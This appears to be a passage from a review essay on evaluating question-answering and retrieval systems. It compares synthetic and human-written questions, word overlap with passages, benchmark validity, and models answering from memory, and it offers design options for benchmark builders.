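Synthetic questions that are too easy could still be useful if better systems score higher on them. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested this on four datasets, with about 100 human questions and 100 synthetic ones for each. Two were SQuAD and ASQA, a public collection of ambiguous questions. The other two contained questions that users had asked a software company's internal chatbots. GPT-4o wrote all the synthetic questions and their reference answers.

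They ranked the same systems on both kinds of question and measured agreement with Kendall's τ. If n systems are ranked twice, C is the number of pairs that come out in the same order both times and D the number that come out in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1) / 2].

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

The first experiment compared four retrieval settings, which differed mainly in how many pieces of text the search could pass to the answering model. Agreement was fairly good, with an average τ of 0.84 using BLEU, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with the reference, and 0.67 using two other measures of similarity to the reference. Four settings make six pairs, so ranking one pair in the wrong order would give a τ of 0.67.

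This was a fairly easy test. One setting supplied a single piece of text and the others up to five or ten. More text generally led to better answers, which almost any sensible set of questions should show. On a measure of whether the search ranks useful text first, the average τ was only 0.08. The top result was usually enough to answer a synthetic question but often not enough to answer one written by a person.

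The second experiment kept the search the same and compared five language models as answer writers. The rankings often disagreed, and τ was negative for some combinations of dataset and measure. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the answering models differed in style, which made their scores more sensitive to how a question was worded. GPT-4o may also have benefited from being compared with reference answers it had written itself. The researchers did not test whether any of these correlations could be due to chance, because they had so few systems to compare.

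Systems scored lower on the human questions throughout, even on SQuAD's, whose writers had seen the passage. Seeing the passage therefore can't be the only reason synthetic questions are easier. The SQuAD comparison is loose, however, because SQuAD's reference answers average about four words, while GPT-4o's were full sentences.

An earlier paper, *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), reached a more optimistic conclusion. It found that tests in which a model wrote both the questions and the relevance judgements gave results similar to those of traditional tests, with little or no bias towards systems based on the same model. It also called for more research on possible biases.

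### What a model knows without the passage

Hiding the passage usually keeps a person from knowing the answer, but a language model may have learned it in training. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, measured how much of this knowledge gets into search queries.

One study used 100 descriptions of people who need information, such as someone whose friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. Crowdworkers who had read only these descriptions had written 10,835 queries, for example "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". Eight language models then wrote about 77,000 queries. The models sometimes received only the description and sometimes also received excerpts or distinctive terms from relevant documents. One model wrote a query about "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms that a worried friend would be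 more likely to find in the search results than to type.

The researchers flagged an idea in a query if it was missing from the description and from every human query on the topic, but prominent in the relevant documents. These are the percentages of flagged ideas, leaving out very general ones:

| What the model received | Flagged ideas |
| --- | --- |
| Description only | 6.8% |
| Description, with an instruction to add nothing unsupported | 6.3% |
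| Description and excerpts from relevant documents | 8.0% |
| Description and ten terms from relevant documents | 10.2% |

This comparison is close to an experiment in which writers either see or don't see the text, except that the writers are models. Showing the models excerpts raised the figure by only about a sixth, so most of this vocabulary appeared without the excerpts. Hiding the documents from a model is therefore not enough to make it write questions as if it didn't know the answer.

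The flags are imprecise. People who checked a sample judged that 45.5% of the flagged ideas required research and that another 45% were things a searcher could have known but hadn't typed. These percentages have no equivalent for questions written by people, because the definition excludes anything a person wrote.

Deleting the flagged words lowered search scores more than deleting the same number of other words from the same queries. But the flagged words explained less than 2% of the variation in scores across all queries, so they are not the main reason synthetic and human queries perform differently.

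Instructing the model to stay within the description reduced the share of queries with at least one flagged idea from 33.5% to 20.7%. Generating hundreds of queries per topic and choosing the one with the fewest flagged ideas eliminated such ideas for 99 of the 100 topics. But deciding what to flag requires a large set of human queries on each topic, and developers generate synthetic queries because they don't have one.

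### Filtering and paraphrasing

Another approach is to let the model see the passage and remove copied wording afterwards. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, did this for questions about 200 Wikipedia articles. They rejected any question that shared four consecutive words with the passage containing its answer, or that scored above 0.35 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. A model paraphrased the remaining questions, which then had to pass the same filter. Filtering, along with dropping some questions to balance the question types, reduced the set from 2,306 questions to 951.

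BM25 still ranked the right passage first for 36.3% of the final questions, compared with 22.7% of Qasper's answer-unknown questions. The Qasper search covered about 1,500 papers instead of 200 articles, which gave BM25 many more wrong passages to choose from, so the figures don't show that the filtered questions were still easier. The filter rejects copied phrases, but many of the remaining questions still shared enough words with their passages for BM25 to find them, since a few rare words are sufficient. Kuehlkamp and colleagues did not test the questions before filtering, so the effect of the filter is unknown.

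Venugopal and colleagues tested search before and after paraphrasing. GPT-4o rewrote 1,500 of their patent questions once, then repeatedly, until each question's overlap with its passage had fallen to half its original level or less. They measured overlap as the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage, with more weight for rare words. Average overlap fell from 0.69 to 0.26. The table gives search scores from 0 to 1 for BM25 and for Qwen3, a dense retriever, with and without extra training on other questions from the same dataset.

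| Retriever | Original questions | Rewritten once | Overlap at least halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.377 | 0.294 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3 with extra training | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.216 |

BM25 lost 77% of its score, and the two versions of Qwen3 lost 48%. BM25 was well ahead of the Qwen3 version without extra training on the original questions, but ended up behind it. Because the passages and the intended answers stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence that copied wording inflates BM25's scores on synthetic questions.

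The 77% probably overestimates the effect of wording. Nobody checked whether the rewritten questions kept their meaning, and a question about a particular chemical may become unanswerable once the chemical's name is removed. The large losses for dense retrieval suggest that this happened. A single rewrite is less likely to damage a question, and it lowered BM25's score by 22% and the scores of the dense retrievers with usable scores by 7% to 10%. The difference, about 12 to 15 points, is a more cautious estimate of how much BM25 had gained from exact wording.

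Rewording can also help BM25, as it did on Natural Questions. In an example from *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025), the query "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" scored 0.23 with BM25. The score rose to 0.35 when a model reworded the query using "make you queasy", and fell to zero for "Coping strategies for nausea resulting from antibiotic use". A model that paraphrases without access to the relevant documents has no information about their wording.

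A model can also be told to avoid the document's wording from the start. The prompt in *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) told the model not to use names or rare words from the source document. On three of four tasks, the synthetic queries then overlapped with their documents about as much as the benchmark's official queries did, and on the fourth they overlapped considerably more. This is one of the few direct comparisons of overlap, but it doesn't show that the model wrote like an ordinary user, because the official queries were also written to avoid the documents' vocabulary.

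### Other reasons for the differences

People word their queries differently for a search engine than for a language model. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (2024), participants tried to work out where a photograph had been taken. Those using a search engine wrote an average of 4.2 words per query, and 17% of their queries were questions. Those using a language model wrote an average of 6.1 words, and 73% of their queries were questions. Neither group knew the answer, so the difference came from the tool.

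Real users sometimes write long questions too. *Search Arena* (2025) collected prompts that 11,650 people sent to language models with web search. The prompts averaged 57.1 words, compared with 16.3 for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The contrast between long synthetic questions and short real ones in Warsaw and Denmark may not hold for people who are used to chatbots. The questions in a test built from old search logs could be too short to represent what these people ask.

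The Danish queries came from logs, so they record what people typed when they wanted something, whereas the Warsaw students were filling in a survey about questions they remembered having. Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that tired respondents may have written less than they would have to a chatbot. The 322 student questions also came from only 89 people, who may have repeated their own habits of wording. With 165 scored questions, the margin of error on the students' results is about eight percentage points either way, not counting the effect of any such repetition. The gap between synthetic and student questions is much larger, at 29 to 37 points.

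If style is a large part of the difference, showing a model some human questions should narrow it. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) reports that scientific search queries written by a model alone were too specific and too formal. When the model was given human examples, judges who didn't know the source found its queries about as realistic as human ones. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) compares queries from people trying to remember the name of something with synthetic versions. The two gave similar search results, except that one dense search found more of the right documents with the original queries.

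Examples don't always work, though. Hussain and Nielbo also included real queries in their prompt as a guide to style, but GPT-5.2's questions were still three times as long as the real ones.

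## What each kind of benchmark can validly measure

In the Warsaw study, the scores on Gemini's synthetic questions were accurate but a poor guide to which search method was best for students. Validity depends on what people conclude from a score, so a benchmark can be valid for one purpose and not another.

### Construct and ecological validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into an ability, a task that stands in for it and a metric for scoring the task. For SQuAD, the ability is reading comprehension, the task is finding an answer in a paragraph, and the metrics are exact match and F1. A score can be misleadingly high if the task doesn't require the ability, or misleadingly low if the metric rejects good answers.

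Comprehension also needs a definition. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) takes its definition from a psychological model of human reading, in which a reader decodes the words and grammar, works out what the text states and how neighbouring statements connect, and builds a coherent picture of the situation. In one of the paper's examples, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps and later goes into a forest. The question "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" should test whether the reader has understood that climbing out was an escape, but someone could get it right just by looking for a place. A question about what would have happened if the mother had been awake is harder to answer this way.

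A test has what psychologists call substantive validity if people reach the right answers by the process it is supposed to assess. Sugawara and colleagues consider this the most important requirement for a reading test.

A reading test should also cover enough of what reading comprehension involves. SQuAD does this poorly, for reasons largely unrelated to the words its questions share with the passages. Sugawara and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of its questions needed only one sentence of the paragraph to answer. Rogers and colleagues add that when every answer has to be a piece of the text, it is hard to ask about the author's intentions or anything the text implies without stating. The short answers in Natural Questions and TyDi QA have much the same limitation, and hiding the passage from question writers does not remove it.

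Ecological validity is how closely a test's conditions resemble those in which people use the tested ability. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) illustrates the idea with a dataset of questions about photographs. The dataset's creators mentioned that the technology could help visually impaired people, but they asked sighted workers to write questions that would stump a smart robot. When other researchers collected photographs and questions from blind people, the questions were often conversational or incomplete, and 21% required reading text in the picture. Existing models struggled with these questions.

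De Vries and colleagues make the same criticism of SQuAD, whose question writers did not need the information they asked about. They consider Natural Questions much more realistic, but still incomplete because each user asks only one question. In a small collection of conversations that they cite, 36% of the questions depended on what came before.

Bean and colleagues treat ecological validity as one part of construct validity, but making a reading test more realistic can make its scores harder to interpret. A test built from real searches may require a program to find a page, guess what the user meant, read the page and decide whether it contains an answer. If the program fails, its score doesn't show which step went wrong. A test of reading alone is easier to interpret, but less like what people do with a search engine.

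### The case against passage-seen questions

The usual objection to SQuAD-style scores has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A score shows comprehension only if a program has to comprehend the text to get it.
2. When a question shares many words with the text, a program can succeed by matching words.
3. Writers who see the passage use more of its words in their questions.
4. Therefore, scores on their questions overstate comprehension.

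It is reasonable to treat a score as evidence of comprehension to the extent that a program without comprehension would have scored lower. Requiring that success be impossible without comprehension would rule out almost every test. A pupil can guess on a multiple-choice exam, for example, but a score of 95% is still informative because guessing hardly ever produces one.

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) measured how well a model could score on SQuAD without the real question or the real passage. QANet, one of the best models at the time, scored 79.1 F1 on the normal task, 14.8 when they gave each passage a random question, and 4.0 when they kept the question but replaced the passage with random words and scattered answers among them. They concluded that SQuAD was unusually well designed, and recommended that every new dataset come with scores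 like these.

These results show that QANet needed both the question and the passage, but a program that only matches words would need both too. Comparing a model with a program that uses one shortcut and nothing else is more informative. If that program scores B and the model scores M, at most B points of the model's score can have come from the shortcut, so at least M − B came from something else.

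Sen and Saffari tested a rule that answers "who" questions with the first person named, and treats other question words similarly. It scored 45.6 points below BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and 37.6 points below it on Natural Questions, so at least that much of BERT's score came from a better method than the rule. That method could still be a cleverer shortcut, so researchers need to test the strongest shortcuts they can think of, including word matching.

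Matching words in the question to words in the passage is enough to answer some questions. In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019) mention a SQuAD question that begins "Along with Canada and the United Kingdom, what country...". Anyone can ignore the rest of the question, search the paragraph for "Canada and the United Kingdom" and answer with the third country nearby, Australia. But matching works only if the shared words appear near the answer and nothing else there looks like an answer. A high overlap count for the whole paragraph doesn't guarantee either condition.

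Writers who see the passage tend to reuse its words, but CoQA's writers saw it and reused few of them. The argument therefore applies to questions that share many words with the passage, whatever process produced them. Researchers can measure this overlap directly, so they don't have to infer it from how a dataset was made.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. The premises show that a program could have earned its score by matching words, so the score doesn't prove comprehension. To show that the score overstates comprehension, a critic also needs evidence that the program did match words and would have done worse without those matches.

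Experiments that remove information can't show whether a model uses that information when it's available. Sugawara and colleagues cite research in which models could still answer many questions after researchers shuffled the words in a sentence or deleted content words. The questions that models answered from shuffled text didn't require normal word order, but the models may still use word order when they have it. People can often make sense of a scrambled sentence too.

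Experiments that make the shortcut lead to a wrong answer are more convincing, because a model that relies on it will then fail. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers added sentences resembling the question, or strings of distracting words, to the passage. Performance fell by more than half, so the models of that period clearly relied on superficial similarity. In the later ALSQA experiment, larger models were harder to mislead, so the same SQuAD score can overstate one model's comprehension much more than another's.

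The objection is therefore right that a SQuAD score doesn't prove comprehension. It is much weaker as a claim that shared wording accounts for most of the score, since BERT still answered over 70% of low-overlap questions exactly right. A high SQuAD score supports the narrower conclusion that a program can find a short answer in a paragraph when the paragraph is certain to contain one and the question's writer could see the paragraph.

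### What can go wrong with answer-unknown questions

A user asked Google what year the US hockey team won the Olympics. Natural Questions accepts 1960 and 1980, because the page paired with the question is about the men's ice hockey team. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger point out that the women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and that field hockey is an Olympic sport too. The user didn't specify a team or sport, so the search engine's choice of page determined which answers count as correct.

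A program that is given the page can at least tell which team the question is about. When Lee and colleagues turned Natural Questions into a search test, they removed the page but kept the answers, so a program that finds the women's team and answers 2018 gets no credit.

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept that real systems have to handle unclear questions. They object that the benchmark counts only one interpretation as correct without acknowledging the ambiguity, which rewards programs that happen to choose that interpretation. If a program is supposed to recognise ambiguity, they say, it should get credit for doing so, for example when it asks the user which team they meant.

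Unfair scoring also affects questions whose writers knew the answer. In a dataset based on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, one question asks who wrote an article about his riverboat days. The reference answer is Mark Twain, and most scoring scripts would reject his real name, Samuel Clemens. Judges on the show could accept either name.

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger also compared two leading SQuAD systems, with F1 scores of about 94 and 98, by inspecting 100 questions on which the higher-scoring system had done better. In 56 cases the two answers were essentially identical, in 7 the reference answers omitted a correct alternative, and in 5 the question was bad, so only about a third of the wins were real. Near the top of a ranking, a difference of a few points may therefore reflect which system has learned the annotators' habits, such as whether to include an extra word.

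Vague questions make this problem worse, and they also make it harder to tell which system is better. A question helps to rank two systems only if one of them is likely to get it right and the other wrong. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger simulated how many questions a test needs to separate two systems with 95% confidence. In one case, the test needed 2,500 questions if all of them were useful in this way, but 15,000 if three-quarters were too easy, too hard or wrongly marked. TyDi QA's small English test may therefore fail to separate systems that differ by a few points.

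Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber warn in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* that tests based on today's searches may miss a good deal, because users tend to avoid difficult questions. A company can still use such a test to measure how well it serves its current users, since many of their questions are simple. But the test leaves out much of the reading ability that a researcher would want to measure in a model.

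### Answering without the passage

A program can also score well on a reading test without using the text if it has already learned the answers. Researchers check for this with a closed-book test, which gives the program the question but not the text.

Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, gave this test to the language model BART on both kinds of dataset, after training it on each dataset's questions and answers, again without the passages. They also report how much of each test set repeated the training data. They counted a question as repeated if its meaning was similar to that of a training question, and an answer as repeated if it also appeared among the training answers.

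| Dataset | Correct without the passage | Repeated questions | Repeated answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 1.5% | 1.0% | 24.0% |
| Natural Questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 61.5% |
| TriviaQA | 24.9% | 33.6% | 78.7% |
| WebQuestions | 30.0% | 27.5% | 59.3% |

BART answered 15 times as many questions correctly on Natural Questions as on SQuAD. Repetition between the training and test data seems to explain much of this difference. On WebQuestions, BART got 609 questions right, and 604 of those answers had appeared in its training data. Many people search for the same things, so a random sample of searches is likely to contain repeats. SQuAD has few repeats, probably because its training and test questions come from different articles.

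Whether the writers knew the answers doesn't fully explain the results in the table. TriviaQA's writers knew the answers, but its results are close to those for Natural Questions, whose writers didn't. Quiz writers and search users both tend to ask about well-known people and events, whereas a SQuAD writer could ask about any detail in the paragraph.

Wang and colleagues also let BART study all the SQuAD passages before the test, including the ones with the answers. Its score rose only to 1.8%. Later models store far more facts. One model tested in *Adaptive-RAG* (2024) gave these exact-match scores with no text, and then with documents that a search program had found:

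| Dataset | No text | With retrieved documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| Natural Questions | 39.8 | 32.4 |
| TriviaQA | 64.0 | 55.2 |

On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the model did better from memory than with retrieved documents. This shows that a program could get a respectable score on either dataset without reading anything. It doesn't show how the model would have done with the gold passage, because the search may have found the wrong pages.

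SQuAD is also easier to answer without the passage than BART's 1.5% suggests. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions this way. Shaier and colleagues measured only 8.7% for GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored only 13.4% with the passage, presumably because exact match rejected correct answers with extra words. The 8.7% is therefore a poor measure of how many questions GPT-4 could answer from memory.

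Two annotators working with Shaier and colleagues judged that 69 of 100 SQuAD questions had a unique answer without the passage. The other 31 presumably depended on the passage for context, like the question about "the divide". These questions are a poor fit for a search test but useful in a reading test, because nobody can reliably answer them from memory.

The gap between what a shortcut allows and what a model does applies here too. A model that knows an answer may still read the passage. To find out, researchers can change the answer in the passage and see whether the model follows the text. Shaier and colleagues did this with SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and kept the original answer among the options. They reported separate results for questions that each model could and couldn't answer without the passage. These are the percentages for Longformer, a reading model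 designed for long texts:

| Questions | Original passage | Altered passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered correctly without the passage | 99.5 | 66.3 |
| Not answered correctly without the passage | 98.4 | 71.4 |

Accuracy fell by 33.2 points on the facts that Longformer seemed to know and by 27.0 points on the others. The difference of about 6 points is a rough estimate of how much memory interfered with reading. It is probably too low, since some of the "known" answers must have been lucky guesses. Most of the drop must have another cause. Perhaps the replacement answers, which a small language model supplied, didn't always make sense.

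Bean and colleagues recommend testing world knowledge separately so that a benchmark doesn't penalise a model for lacking facts it was never meant to test. The same measurement can prevent a model from getting credit for reading when it only remembered. If a model answers a proportion p of the questions with the passage and c without it, then

share of unknown answers found by reading = (p − c) / (1 − c).

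A model that scores 90% with the passage and 40% without it uses the passage to answer about 83% of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. If it scored 16% without the passage, the figure would be 88%. Both figures assume that the passage never makes the model miss a question it would otherwise get right. Researchers can avoid that assumption by reporting results only for questions the model got wrong without the passage.

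### What researchers want a benchmark for

Clark and colleagues want researchers' conclusions to match what people need to know. They worry that an artificially easy dataset could make a problem look solved and lead researchers to abandon promising work. They also welcome some of the ambiguity that Boyd-Graber and Börschinger want to remove, because they think uncertainty about the right answer is natural and often goes with difficult, interesting questions.

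Defenders of probing questions value the control they give a writer who knows the answer. The writer can decide which skill a question tests and rule out rival answers in advance. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger quote a quiz question about the television doctor Gregory House that includes a warning that he is not Sherlock Holmes, although his address is also 221B. Such details can also make a question easier to search for. The two authors admit that such questions are artificial, but argue that they are no more so than a university exam.

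However, they also recommend that researchers try answering their own questions, as quiz organisers do, and list faults in SQuAD that this would have revealed. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber also blame SQuAD's shortcuts on priming and hurried crowdworkers. In their view, SQuAD's writers knew the answers, as quiz writers do, but didn't take the same care. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the remedy for SQuAD's flaws is better-written tests or real users' questions.

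Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber trace the two approaches to different traditions. One began at Cranfield, where researchers compared library catalogues by how well they served people looking for information. They associate the other with Manchester, where Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by interrogation. They consider both worthwhile and ask researchers to state which goal they are pursuing. They note that the world accepted IBM's Watson as better at *Jeopardy!* than two human champions after only 122 answers, whereas tests built from user queries need thousands of questions and may still fail to distinguish between systems. But they suggest that the shift from winning a quiz to serving users may have contributed to Watson's commercial difficulties.

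This division by purpose is convincing, but using real queries doesn't make the whole test realistic. Rogers and colleagues notice that pairing each query with one document makes the test resemble probing. Natural Questions is more realistic in its wording than in its task, because the person who asked about the hockey team wanted to know a year, not whether one particular page contained the answer.

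Rogers and colleagues are also cautious about using exams written for people instead. A model trained on thousands of exam questions can learn patterns in how examiners write them, so an exam that works well for pupils may be a poor test of a model.

Benchmark papers often give no evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers intend. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact match contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review covers far more than reading tests, but it shows that the debate about SQuAD had not made such checks routine.

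### Choosing how to collect questions and report scores

Someone building a reading benchmark has several ways to reduce the effect of repeated wording or to measure it.

| Choice | Gain | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the passage from question writers | They have no wording to copy, and may ask what real users would ask | Many questions are vague or have no answer in the text, and other people have to find the answers |
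| Show writers only a title or summary | Questions stay closer to the text's subject, so more of them have answers | Writers can borrow names and terms from what they see |
| Take the answer from a second text | The writer knows the answer but hasn't seen the wording the program will read | The texts may disagree, or the second may lack the answer |
| Require paraphrase | The builder controls overlap directly | Questions may sound unnatural or change meaning |
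| Report scores by overlap | It is cheap and works on existing benchmarks | Low-overlap questions may be harder for other reasons |

Hiding the passage from question writers makes the most sense for testing a system that real users will question. A builder who does this should expect to pay for many questions that end up without answers, as about 60% did in TyDi QA. Discarding those questions reduces annotation work but makes the test less realistic.

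NewsQA's low share of unanswerable questions suggests that showing annotators a summary considerably reduces the number of questions they write that the text doesn't answer. A shorter preview, such as a title, shows them less of the text's vocabulary, so they borrow fewer words from it, but more of their questions will be unanswerable.

Using a second text has a clear advantage over hiding the passage when testing whether a program can connect different wordings, because the writer can still ask a precise question with a known answer. Most of DuoRC's questions didn't have the same answer in both film summaries, but about 35,000 did, which is plenty for a test. It is harder to find pairs of texts that independently describe the same events. Such pairs often exist for films and news stories, but usually not for technical manuals.

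Paraphrase works with any text, but someone has to check each new question against the old one. Banning the passage's names as well as its ordinary words can turn questions into riddles, but if names are allowed, a search program may still use them to find the right passage. Allowing names is better for a reading test, where the program already has the passage and the aim is to stop it from matching ordinary vocabulary.

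Every benchmark could report scores by word overlap between question and passage, whatever the source of its questions. For each question, *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) identified the passage sentence that shared the most words with it, ignoring very common words and differences in word endings. It then compared questions whose answer was in that sentence with the rest. This is better than counting shared words across the whole passage because it measures whether the shared words lead to the answer, as they must for matching to work. SQuAD has so few low-overlap questions that a builder would also have to write more.

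None of these choices stops a model from answering from memory. One possibility is to test models that know very little. *Knowledgeless Language Models* describes training on anonymised text, which lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's closed-book score on SQuAD from 39.7% to 1.9%. If such a model answers correctly when it has the passage, the answer almost certainly came from the passage. But this method requires training a new model, so it can't show how an existing one gets its answers.

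Changing the texts works for any model. Sugawara and colleagues suggest using fiction, or asking the same question about several slightly different versions of a passage. If the princess goes to a forest in one version and a harbour in another, a program can't get both right by remembering a story. It could still answer correctly by picking the only place mentioned, so each version should contain a second place that she doesn't visit.

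Invented passages make a test less like ordinary use, so its builder may want a separate set of real questions to check whether the results carry over. De Vries and colleagues recommend starting with small, realistic test sets, because realistic training data is expensive to collect in bulk. Researchers could then train a model on cheaper questions, written by annotators who had seen the passage, and still test it on questions people actually ask.
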